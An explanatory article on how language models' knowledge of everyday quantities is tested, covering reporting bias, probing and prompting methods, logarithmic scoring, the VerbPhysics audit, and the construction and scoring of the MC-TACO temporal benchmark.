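# Testing whether language models know everyday quantities: datasets and scoring

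## What numeric commonsense is and how a model can be asked about it

Numeric commonsense is knowledge of everyday quantities that most people share, for example that an ant has six legs, a dog weighs tens of kilograms, and a concert lasts a couple of hours. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) began *How Large Are Lions?* with questions like how much a lion weighs and when people eat breakfast, and remarked that most people know at least an approximate answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. To test whether they learn everyday quantities this way, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is one such question together with its reference answer, the value or label that the benchmark counts as correct.

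The benchmarks differ mostly in the kind of answer they require. In VerbPhysics, the model judges which of two objects is bigger, heavier or faster. In MC-TACO, it judges whether a stated duration, frequency or time is plausible, and in NumerSense it fills in a number word missing from a sentence. Fermi questions require an estimate, such as the number of tennis balls that fit in a school bus. Distributions over Quantities collects measurements from web pages, which a tester can use for reference values.

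### Exact counts, typical values and ranges

Some everyday quantities have one right value. A bird, for example, has two legs. Other quantities, such as the mass of a dog, have a typical value and a plausible range around it, because a mastiff weighs at least ten times as much as a small terrier. A measurement estimate is an approximate value for a physical or temporal property of a thing or event, such as its mass, length, price or duration.

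How an item should be scored depends on the kind of answer it calls for. A leg count needs an exact match, a dog's mass needs a measure of how far off the estimate is, and a range must contain the true value without being uselessly wide. A benchmark that stores "20 kg" as a dog's mass and accepts only that number will mark down reasonable estimates. This fault is easy to spot by reading the rejected answers.

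*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which follows a framework by Whiting and Watts, counts a statement as common sense when nearly everyone in a population agrees with it and can also predict that the others agree. By that standard, "a lion weighs more than a person" safely counts as common sense, while a lion's mass to the nearest kilogram is specialist knowledge. What counts also depends on the population. All but 10 of the 2,141 people who rated statements for that framework lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas of what a haircut costs or when dinner starts.

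### Estimation tests for people

Neuropsychologists asked people such questions before anyone put them to a language model. Shallice and Evans devised the Cognitive Estimation Task, 15 questions with no readily known answer, and found that patients with frontal lobe damage gave bizarrely high or low estimates. MacPherson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Bringing the Cognitive Estimation Task into the 21st Century*, wrote updated questions and tried them on 184 healthy British volunteers. They scored each answer by its percentile among all the volunteers' answers. An answer between the 20th and 80th percentiles received no penalty points, and one below the 5th or above the 95th received three. They also dropped questions that were predominantly British or whose answers varied too widely to define a normal answer.

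*The Biber Cognitive Estimation Test* (Bullard, Fein and colleagues, 2004) presents another such test, with five questions each on time, quantity, weight and distance. According to *Assessing Cognitive Estimation and Its Effects on Community Integration*, an answer is correct if it lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal sample.

The survey *Representing Numbers in NLP* (2021) largely introduced the idea to language processing. It divides work on numbers into seven tasks, according to whether the numbers are exact or approximate and whether they are abstract or grounded (tied to a unit or a thing in the world). Measurement estimation is approximate and grounded. The survey describes it as a task from psychology, such as estimating the number of seeds in a watermelon or the weight of a telephone.

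The clinical tests compare a person with other people, whereas language benchmarks usually compare a model with one reference answer. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, a standard piano has 88 keys, but volunteers in a study by MacPherson and colleagues guessed 66 on average, with answers from 4 to 200. A model that answers 66 matches the average human guess but is a quarter too low. Anyone writing test items has to decide whether they want humanlike answers or correct ones. The number of piano keys, though exact, is probably not numeric commonsense.

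Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024) gave the clinical test to four language models in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*. The 21 questions, asked in Italian, included one about the height of a traffic light. GPT-4 scored in the normal human range. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was borderline on the size of its errors, though few of its answers were bizarre. Both models are now outdated, but the method can still be used to check whether a model's errors are similar in size to people's.

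### Why text is a poor source for the obvious

*Verb Physics* (Forbes and Choi, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a sentence that people rarely write, "My house is bigger than me." Writers leave out what their readers already know, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. As a result, text tends to omit the obvious and dwell on the exceptional, which is called reporting bias.

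*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed the effect in counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". People wrote about their eyes nearly 400 times as often as about their spleens, though almost everyone has both. Writers are more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two, so a program that merely counted phrases would overestimate how common one-legged men are. Measurements can be distorted in the same way, because the owner of a record-breaking dog has more reason to publish its weight than the owner of a 20-kilogram dog.

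Text contains indirect clues about quantities. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler, and Forbes and Choi built their method on such implications of verbs. Gordon and Van Durme pointed to presuppositions, such as how "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Clues like these help with comparisons and small counts. They help much less with magnitudes, since "entered" doesn't indicate how many metres tall or wide the house is.

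Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time judged common but unstated things better than raw text counts would allow, but overestimated very rare ones. More recently, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that handle both images and text. They searched LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images, for words that signal counting. Such words occurred in 8.8% of captions, but only an estimated 1.7% of captions counted something visible in the picture. Larger models and more data did not by themselves produce the missing skills, but captions written under instructions to include the unstated details did help. Counting the people in a photograph is different from knowing how many legs an ant has, so the result applies to everyday quantities only by analogy, but it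 is a reason not to assume that more text will overcome reporting bias.

### Ways of getting an answer out of a model

A tester can look for numeric knowledge inside a language model with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the language model's internal representations. These are the long lists of numbers into which the language model turns each word or piece of a word. To test for mass, the tester records the representations of many animals' names, trains the probe on some of them with the animals' known masses, and checks its predictions for the rest. Good predictions show that the representations contain information about mass, but not whether the language model uses it when answering a question. It can also be unclear whether the language model or the probe learned about mass, since a probe with enough training examples may learn that words resembling "elephant"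 go with large numbers. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may have been too simple or have read the wrong layer. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

The other methods are behavioural, which means they give the model text and study its output. One is to leave a blank in a sentence and see which words the model rates most probable there. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan, 2023) gives the example of tigers that weigh a hidden number of pounds, with 600 as the reference answer. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of some 250 studies, distinguishes masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, from autoregressive models, which predict the next word. A masked model gives a probability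 for every candidate in the blank. With an autoregressive model, the tester can instead write each number into the sentence, compute the probability of each version, and rank them.

Ranking works well for small exact counts, where the candidates are words such as "two" and "four". It works less well for measurements, because many models split numbers into arbitrary pieces. In one scheme that Thawani and colleagues describe, 799 becomes "79" and "9", and shares no piece with 800. The ranking also depends on the sentence around the blank, so the right number may rank low because of the wording rather than a lack of knowledge. Rewording the sentence and ranking again will usually reveal this.

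Questions with fixed options are the easiest to score. The model picks whether a lion is bigger than, smaller than or about as big as a wolf, or whether two hours is a plausible length for a concert. But guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, and a correct comparison doesn't include a magnitude. A model can rank the lion above the wolf and still be unable to tell whether a lion weighs 20 kilograms or 200. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, which is another reason not to infer a sense of scale from correct comparisons. The format can also shift the score. All the text-generating models that Kamath and colleagues tested counted better when they wrote a number within a given range than when they picked from a list of options.

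The most direct method is to have the model write a number, such as the weight of a dog. This gives a magnitude and matches how people use these systems. The tester then has to deal with units, answers such as "it depends on the breed", and numbers that may change from one run to the next. A good estimate doesn't show whether the model remembered the value or worked it out, and a single number doesn't show how much dogs vary. Asking for a range captures that variation, but a model can avoid missing the true value by giving a very wide range, so the score needs to account for the range's width as well as whether it contains the true value.

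Whatever the method, a model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems in which irrelevant details, often numbers, distract from an obvious requirement. For example, a car wash may be close enough to walk to, but the car has to be there to be washed. These details often misled the models, and failures were more common when there were more distracting numbers. But in many of the failed cases that the researchers followed up, the model produced the relevant knowledge once they removed the original framing. Testers should therefore ask for the quantity on its own before concluding that the model doesn't know it.

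Results also depend on whether, before the test, the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. A zero-shot test uses a model without this training. Chang and Bergen left fine-tuned models out of their survey because fine-tuning can teach accidental links between wording and labels, and can even erase what a model had learned earlier. A high fine-tuned score may therefore reflect the training examples as much as the original model, so it should not be compared directly with a zero-shot score.

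### Orders of magnitude and logarithms

Everyday quantities range from grams to tonnes and from seconds to centuries. For many purposes, whether an estimate is off by a factor of two or a hundred matters more than how many kilograms it is off by. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log₁₀, is the exponent that 10 needs to equal that number, so log₁₀ 10 is 1, log₁₀ 100 is 2, log₁₀ 1,000 is 3, and numbers between these have logarithms in between. The log error is log₁₀ of the estimate minus log₁₀ of the reference answer.

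Suppose the reference answer for a dog is 20 kg, whose logarithm is about 1.30.

| Estimate | Difference in kg | log₁₀ of estimate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | −19.8 | −0.70 | −2.00 |
| 40 kg | +20 | 1.60 | +0.30 |
| 2,000 kg | +1,980 | 3.30 | +2.00 |

The first two estimates, 40 kg and 0.2 kg, have about the same error in kilograms, although 40 kg is the weight of a large dog and 0.2 kg is closer to that of a hamster. The logarithm separates them, and it treats 0.2 kg and 2,000 kg alike because each is off by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. An estimate that is twice the right answer has a log error of 0.30, whether the object is a dog or a ship. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so an estimate of "0 kg" needs a separate scoring rule.

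A coarser method is to check only whether the power of ten is right. In scientific notation, 600 is 6 × 10², where 6 is the mantissa and 2 is the exponent, and the tester checks only the exponent. Elazar and colleagues did something similar when they checked their web measurements with human raters. Their median speed for a car was 99.7 km/h, which they widened to a range of 10 to 100 km/h before asking raters whether it fitted a typical car. A median of 101 km/h would have fallen in the next range, 100 to 1,000 km/h, although the base-10 logarithms of the two speeds differ by less than 0.01.

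## Asking which of two objects is bigger, heavier or faster

A comparison is the simplest way to test knowledge of size, because it requires no unit, measured value or rule for how close an estimate must be. People judge which of two objects is heavier, and the model's score is the share of items on which it agrees with them. VerbPhysics, which Forbes and Choi published in 2017, is the usual point of reference for such tests. An audit two years later found serious faults in it, so readers need to know which version of the data a VerbPhysics score comes from.

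### From verbs to pairs of objects

Forbes and Choi built the dataset around verbs because they wanted to learn about objects from the way people write about handling them. They took about 1,100 verbs from 50 classes in a linguist's classification of English verbs and kept the 100 that occurred most often in a Google collection of phrases from books. Each verb can appear in several frames, which are sentence patterns with open slots, such as "x threw y". Each preposition that can follow the verb gives another frame. Paid online crowd workers helped remove implausible patterns, which left 813 frames. For the objects, Forbes and Choi took pairs of nouns that filled the slots of these frames together more often than chance would predict. They then removed abstract nouns using a dictionary database, which left 3,656 pairs.

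Crowd workers then compared each pair on five dimensions: size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. Strength means durability, so diamond is stronger than glass. Rigidness is the opposite of flexibility, so glass is more rigid than a wire. Workers could answer that the first object exceeds the second, the second exceeds the first, the two are about equal, or there is no general relation. They answered the same questions about the frames, for example whether people are usually bigger than the things they throw.

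Forbes and Choi kept a label if at least two of three workers chose it, and dropped the item if that label was "no general relation". This left 2,184 object pairs for speed, 2,586 for weight and similar numbers for the other dimensions, or 12,012 items in all, plus 420 to 615 frames per dimension. Two-thirds agreement is a fairly loose standard. At least two of three people picking at random among four answers would match 62.5% of the time, which is the baseline for the reported agreement of 90–95% on object pairs. All three workers agreed on 59% of the pairs for size, but on only 38% for speed.

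### What "x threw y" implies

When x throws y, x is usually bigger and heavier than y, and y moves faster. Forbes and Choi used this kind of implication in both directions. A program that knows people are bigger than basketballs, and finds many sentences in which people throw basketballs, can guess that throwers are generally bigger than what they throw. It can then guess that people are bigger than any other object they often throw, even if no sentence compares the two.

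The program makes all these guesses together, in a network with one node for each object pair and one for each frame. Each dimension has its own copy of these nodes. Each node holds probabilities for "greater", "about equal" and "less". A link joins an object pair to a frame if the two objects occur in that frame notably often. Other links join similar verbs, similar objects, and dimensions that tend to vary together, such as size and weight.

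Nearly all the links make the nodes they join more likely to have the same label. If the node at one end is certainly "greater", the link passes a weight of 0.7 for "greater", 0.1 for "about equal" and 0.2 for "less" to the other end. A node multiplies the weights that reach it. With two such links, "greater" gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, "about equal" gets 0.01 and "less" gets 0.04, which makes "greater" about 91% probable after rescaling. The process starts from a small set of labelled nodes, called seeds, and from the guesses of a simple classifier that uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it tends to occur with.

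Forbes and Choi published their results for frames and object pairs in separate tables, which are easy to confuse because they have the same columns. The accuracies below are for the test halves of the data. In these results, the joint model had labels for 5% of the frames and 20% of the object pairs when tested on frames, and the reverse when tested on object pairs.

| Items and method | Size | Weight | Strength | Rigidness | Speed | Overall |
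|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, commonest label | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Frames, word vectors only | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Frames, joint model | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Object pairs, commonest label | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Object pairs, word vectors only | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Object pairs, joint model | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

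The joint model's clearest gains over word vectors were for the size and weight of frames, but those gains depended on the object labels. When Forbes and Choi supplied labels for only 5% of the object pairs instead of 20%, the joint model's accuracy on the size of frames fell to 0.55, no better than word vectors alone. For object pairs, which are closer to what most people mean by numeric commonsense, the joint model added only four points overall and did slightly worse than word vectors on speed.

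### The baseline trap

The joint model's highest score in the table is 0.87, for the speed of frames, but a baseline that always gives the most common label scores 0.88 there because nearly nine in ten speed frames have the same label. The test half has roughly 210 speed frames, so the difference is about two items. The model's score is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about speed.

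The rigidness column for frames may have the same problem. Always guessing the most common label scored only 0.20 there, but the most common of three labels must cover at least a third of the items. Presumably Forbes and Choi took the label from the seed set, and it was rare in the test half. They mention that "about equal" was never the right answer for a frame in the seed set, so there were in effect two labels. The joint model's 0.80 and the baseline's 0.20 add up to 1, as they would if the model had given the other label almost every time. Only the label counts could show whether it did. Testers can avoid this problem by counting the labels in the test set and reporting the share of the most common one beside every score, separately for each dimension.

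Random guessing among three labels, which Forbes and Choi list at 0.33, is too low a baseline because always choosing the same label already scores about 0.5 on object pairs.

### The 2019 audit

Elazar and colleagues got low scores when they first tried their web measurements on VerbPhysics, so they read a sample of 100 items, 20 from each dimension. They agreed with only 57% of the labels and judged 47% of the items not comparable. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap a little.

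They traced their disagreements mostly to three kinds of item. In (father, clothes, big), "clothes" covers everything from a sock to an overcoat. In (seal, place, big), "place" is abstract. In (friend, bed, strong), the dimension doesn't fit, since it is unclear what it would mean for a friend to be more durable than a bed. Many such items probably result from how Forbes and Choi chose the pairs. Friends and beds occur in the same sentences because people lie on beds, even though nobody needs to compare the two. Workers could answer that there was no general relation, but an item was dropped only if two of the three did so.

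The audit also found two kinds of leakage from the training data into the test set. In 95.7% of test items, at least one object had already appeared in training. If "house" is the bigger object in most training pairs, a fine-tuned model can learn to answer "house" whatever the other object is. In 3.5% of test items, the answer followed from two training items. For example, if a person outweighs a fox and a fox outweighs a goose, a person outweighs a goose. Elazar and colleagues made a new split without either kind of leakage, which left 8,209 of the 12,012 items. The best model of the time, by Yang and colleagues (2018), scored 76% on the original split, but 70% on the new development set and 71% on the new test set.

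A tester can detect leakage between the training and test sets by listing the objects in each and counting the overlap. The tester can also train a model that sees only one of the two objects in each pair. If this model clearly does better than always guessing the most common label, some of the score comes from associations with single words. Leakage matters only for fine-tuned models and probes, because a zero-shot model is not trained on the training set.

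Elazar and colleagues then had new crowd workers relabel the 7,322 items on size, weight and speed, which web measurements can answer, and check whether each comparison made sense. They discarded 59.5% of the items, mostly as not comparable, and kept 2,964. On the remaining items, the new labels closely matched the old ones, with a kappa of 90.2 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 100 is perfect). So the original workers had mostly answered correctly when an answer existed, and the main problem was the questions. This release has no cleaned version of the strength and rigidness items, which are probably the hardest to write well. The cleaned labels and the leak-free split are also separate sets, so a fine-tuned model's score on the cleaned set may still benefit from leakage.

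### Two other sets of pairs

Because the cleaned set was so small, Elazar and colleagues also built a new one. They used a program to expand a few example words into a longer list of the same category, then paired objects from that list. Crowd workers compared the objects in each pair on mass, length, speed or price. The new set has 4,773 items and a kappa of 77.1, which is lower than for the cleaned VerbPhysics items, perhaps because similar objects are harder to compare.

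The third set in their evaluation, RELATIVE, is older than VerbPhysics. It comes from *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?* (Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2016), which compared the sizes of 41 physical objects. Annotators could answer "not obvious", as they did for a bird and a microscope, and the researchers dropped those pairs along with any on which the annotators disagreed. About 350 comparisons remained. The researchers then added every pair whose order followed from these, bringing the total to 486 of 820 possible pairs.

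This procedure gives clean labels but removes most of the difficult items. The items are also far from independent. Each object occurs in about 24 pairs, so a model that is wrong about the size of a window can get several items wrong. Bagherinezhad and colleagues' own method, which combined web text with the relative sizes of objects in photographs, scored 83.5%.

The table shows test accuracies from Elazar and colleagues. Their method looks up measurements that occur near each object's name on web pages and compares the medians for the two objects. The narrow version uses only measurements within three words of the name.

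| Method | Cleaned VerbPhysics | New set | RELATIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest label, or chance for RELATIVE | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Web medians, whole sentence | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Web medians, within three words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Yang and colleagues' model falls from 0.87 on the cleaned set to 0.57 on the new one. The sets differ in several ways, including the categories, the closeness of the two objects and the absence of leakage in the new set, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The same model's accuracy on "size comparison" can therefore differ by 30 points between datasets. On RELATIVE, the best web method, which used measurements from within ten words, reached 0.877, about nine more correct items out of 486 than Yang and colleagues' model.

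The cleaned set contains valid but odd comparisons, such as a wife with a ship, which Elazar and colleagues use to show how the methods differ. Word vectors place "wife" near "person", so Yang and colleagues' model could use what it had learned about people. The web method relied on measurements found near the word "wife" and got the item wrong, but it was right when the researchers entered "person" instead.

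### Comparing sizes by filling in a blank

Yang and colleagues' model needed training examples, and later researchers wanted to know what a language model could do without them. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used sentences of the form "The size of a nail is usually much … than the size of a house" and checked whether the model rated "larger" or "smaller" more probable in the gap. They grouped objects by their median size in the web measurements and corrected the errors by hand.

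RoBERTa-Large, a masked language model, scored 84% zero-shot. Four similar models scored between 50% and 56%, close to guessing. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-Large reached 91%, but a baseline with only word vectors and no language model reached 74%, so much of a fine-tuned model's score on this task can come from the training examples.

As a control, Talmor and colleagues removed every word except the two objects and the blank. RoBERTa-Large's accuracy, averaged over different amounts of training, fell by 26 points, which suggests that the model used the rest of the sentence. The 84% is still a favourable figure, because the researchers tried several wordings and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy.

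The published grid of answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, shows where the model failed. Most errors involved objects next to each other in size. The model also contradicted itself, calling a nail smaller than a pen and a pen smaller than a nail, and a house larger than an airplane and an airplane larger than a house. It answered "larger" for most comparisons with the sun, apparently regardless of the rest of the sentence. A tester can find such contradictions without reference answers by asking each question in both orders and counting the pairs of answers that cannot both be true.

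### When the context reverses the usual order

A model can answer an ordinary comparison from general knowledge and ignore the sentence around it. *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) tests for this with 1,112 examples generated from 139 templates. Some describe an ordinary situation, such as a key box that contains a key. Others reverse the usual order, so general knowledge gives the wrong answer. For example, a key box that contains a monitor must be bigger than the monitor.

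GPT-3 scored 0.856 on the ordinary examples and 0.415 on the reversed ones. With two options, a score below 0.5 means the model usually gave the everyday order even though the sentence contradicted it. GPT-3 did better on reversed examples that contained "in" or "into" (0.567) than on those where only the verb implied which object was bigger (0.296). People scored 0.814 on the ordinary examples and 0.798 on the reversed ones. They scored only 0.791 when there was no context, so perhaps a fifth of the items are debatable or were answered carelessly.

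A model that has learned the usual sizes of objects can still score low on reversed examples. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, scored 0.515 on them, better than GPT-3, but it scored only 0.495 without context. It had not learned the usual order, which can lead a model to wrong answers on reversed examples. A tester therefore needs both scores, because the score on reversed examples alone can make a model that hasn't learned sizes look better than one that has.

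The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists a house inside a light bulb as a case that models get wrong, but its evidence is a 2023 test of GPT-3 by Kondo and colleagues. GPT-3 is long outdated, so the result should not count against current models until someone repeats the test on them.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight, then judged which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For one group, the researchers shuffled the order so that it matched the real one for exactly half of the questions at each distance between the two animals in the order. Someone who relied only on real-world weights would therefore get exactly half of the questions right.

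### Comparing written quantities

Unlike a question about two objects, "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" requires no knowledge of any object. The model has to combine each number with its unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* examines how seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families do this. It measures an item's difficulty by the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. In this example it is log₁₀ 110 − log₁₀ 1.2 + log₁₀ 0.01 − log₁₀ 1, or about −0.04, where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of a centimetre and a metre in metres. The minus sign means that the second quantity is larger, and the value's closeness to zero means that the two are nearly equal.

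The models were accurate when the ratio was large, but much less accurate when the quantities were nearly equal. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. If the model converted both quantities to a common unit, the true difference between them should predict its preference well. Two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, predicted it better. These cues conflict in "110 cm or 1.2 m", where 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. For one of the Qwen3 models, on metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the two cues explained 76%. Altering the parts of the models' internal representations that correspond to these cues also shifted their answers, which suggests that the models use the cues.

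Models also have trouble comparing numbers written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that GPT-4.1 makes many mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered only 50–70% of such questions correctly, though probes of their internal representations identified the larger number much more reliably. In both studies the models answered immediately, and a model that first writes out the conversion may do better.

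A question such as "Is a baseball bat longer than 110 cm?" tests both whether a model knows how long a bat is and whether it can compare two lengths, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either. To separate them, the tester can ask for the bat's length in centimetres and let a program do the comparison.

### Recent models

There seem to be no published VerbPhysics scores for models from 2025 or 2026, at least among preprints. The closest recent test is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten open models to compare pairs from ten kinds of entity, such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two buildings is taller. Most of the answers are encyclopedic facts rather than everyday knowledge, but the test also asked each model for the two quantities in a comparison separately, which VerbPhysics never did.

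Every model's numerical estimates for two entities implied the right order more often than the model picked the right entity when asked directly. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, were barely above chance when they picked directly. Larger models picked better, although their estimates were not always more accurate than those of smaller models.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Lehmann and colleagues worded each numerical question in three ways and used the answer in which the model was most confident. When an answer contained several numbers, they used the one closest to the truth. For the direct comparisons, they averaged over all twelve prompts. This favours the numerical questions, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

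To see what the models relied on, the researchers selected items so that each possible shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time. The strongest shortcut was the order of the two names. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position that the model favored. Models also tended to pick the more famous entity, and accuracy was generally lower when the question asked for the smaller entity. Letting three of the models reason before they answered raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. But in many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

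None of the ten models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far more capable. If one of their answers differs from an original VerbPhysics label, the item should be checked first, because so many items failed the audit. Anyone running such a test today should start from the cleaned set, ask every question in both orders and with both "bigger" and "smaller", and read each disagreement.

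A model can also be tested against people's ratings, which cover a whole category without the need to choose pairs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a model's internal representations to place the members of a category on a scale, such as animals by speed, and compared the results with human ratings. The median correlation over 52 combinations of category and feature was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

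### Order without magnitude

A model whose mass estimates were all 100 times too small, with a lion at 1.9 kg and a wolf at 0.4 kg, could still get a perfect score on weight in VerbPhysics, because dividing every mass by the same number doesn't change their order. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 have the same limitation.

Marking each answer right or wrong also doesn't measure the size of the error. A model loses one point whether it rates a nail as bigger than a pen or bigger than the sun. Overall accuracy then depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains.

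A tester who has reference values can recover some of this information by grouping the items by the ratio between the two objects' values. If a model is right 95% of the time when one object is ten times as heavy as the other, but 60% of the time when it is only 1.5 times as heavy, it can distinguish orders of magnitude but not much finer differences. Comparisons with familiar objects can also put rough limits on a value. If a model knows what cats and people weigh, and judges a dog to be heavier than a 5 kg cat and lighter than a 70 kg person, it has narrowed the dog's weight to a range of a little over one order of magnitude.

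Testers can usually tell more easily whether a model that ranks objects correctly also has the scale right if they ask for the number as well. *NewtPhys* (2026), a benchmark based on images, includes both kinds of question. For the same scene, one question asks for the mass of a particular lunch bag, and another asks which visible object has the greatest mass.

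## Asking which durations, frequencies and times are plausible

Unlike comparisons, plausibility questions test magnitude, because the model has to accept or reject a stated quantity, such as nine hours for a speech. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual benchmark, MC-TACO (short for "multiple choice temporal commonsense"). Each question comes with a sentence of context and several candidate answers. The model labels each candidate "likely" or "unlikely", and more than one can be right.

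### How Zhou and colleagues built MC-TACO

Zhou and colleagues randomly selected the context sentences from an earlier reading-comprehension dataset. A crowd worker read a sentence and wrote a question about time and a correct answer. The question had to fit one of five categories, and no word or phrase in the sentence could give the answer away. Two more workers checked the question, and Zhou and colleagues kept it only if both approved. Each checker also added one right and one wrong answer, giving each question three right answers and two wrong ones.

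A program then expanded these to up to 20 candidates. It changed numbers, units and time words, for example from "1 day" to "10 days" or from "once a week" to "twice a month". If that gave too few candidates, it hid one word at a time and used BERT, a masked language model, to generate replacements. For answers that describe events, such as "he left the house", it substituted similar phrases from a pool of 60,000.

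In the last step, four workers labelled each candidate as likely, unlikely or invalid. A candidate stayed in the dataset only if all four chose "likely" or all four chose "unlikely". This left 1,893 questions with 13,225 candidates, about seven per question.

| Category | What a question asks | Questions | Candidates per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long an event takes | 440 | 9.4 |
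| Frequency | How often an event happens | 433 | 8.5 |
| Typical time | When an event happens | 371 | 6.8 |
| Ordering | What happens before or after an event | 370 | 5.4 |
| Stationarity | Whether a state lasts very long or indefinitely | 279 | 3.1 |

Only the duration and frequency categories are mainly about quantities, and they make up 46% of MC-TACO's questions. Typical time mixes clock times and dates with words such as "morning", while ordering and stationarity involve almost no numbers. An overall MC-TACO score therefore only partly measures numeric commonsense. The data files give the category of every candidate, so a tester can score duration and frequency separately.

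Some of the numeric questions are strange. For example, the sample entry in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MC-TACO* asks how often a man called Abdalonymus died and offers the answer "every two years", which is labelled wrong. A model can reject that answer without knowing how often anything happens.

Hugging Face lists 561 questions for development and 1,332 for the test. Zhou and colleagues left out a training set because they wanted models to rely on the knowledge of the world they already had and use the development questions only to learn the task. When they fine-tuned BERT on growing amounts of data, it stopped improving after about 2,500 candidate answers.

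### Exact match and question-level F1

MC-TACO has two scores. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model labels every candidate correctly. F1 gives partial credit, and for a single question it combines two quantities:

- Precision (P) is the share of the candidates the model accepted that are in fact likely.
- Recall (R) is the share of the likely candidates that the model accepted.

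F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and the reported score is the average F1 over all questions. The Hugging Face card calls F1 a geometric mean, which would give slightly different numbers.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a typical error with a sentence in which the chairman of the company Ratners says that a deal remains of "substantial benefit". The question is "How long did the chairman speak?" The answers "30 minutes" and "1 hour" are likely, while "9 hours" and "twenty seconds" are unlikely. BERT connected speaking with minutes and hours but did not distinguish 1 hour from 9 hours.

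| Candidates accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes, 1 hour, 9 hours | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All four | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

In many other benchmarks, "exact match" means instead that a single written answer is identical to the reference answer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of calendar arithmetic, uses the term this way. The two kinds of score are not comparable.

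On MC-TACO, exact match also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. If a model labels 90% of candidates correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all the candidates right for about 72% of questions with 3.1 candidates, but for only 37% of questions with 9.4. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (2020) reports an exact match of 57.6% for BERT on stationarity and 33.4% on duration. Under the same rough assumption of independent errors, those scores correspond to labelling about 84% of single candidates correctly for stationarity and 89% for duration. BERT's lower exact match on duration may therefore come from the number of candidates rather than from knowing less about durations. A tester can avoid this problem by also reporting the accuracy on single candidates for each category.

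### The 2019 results

All the systems in this table are long outdated, but later papers still quote the human scores and the baselines.

| Method | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 36.2 | 8.1 |
| Always "likely" | 49.8 | 12.1 |
| Always "unlikely" | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT with unit normalization | 69.9 | 42.7 |
| One human expert, 100 questions | 87.1 | 75.8 |

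Always answering "likely" gives a higher F1 (49.8) than always answering "unlikely", but always answering "unlikely" gives the higher exact match (17.4), so a tester should report each score alongside its own baseline.

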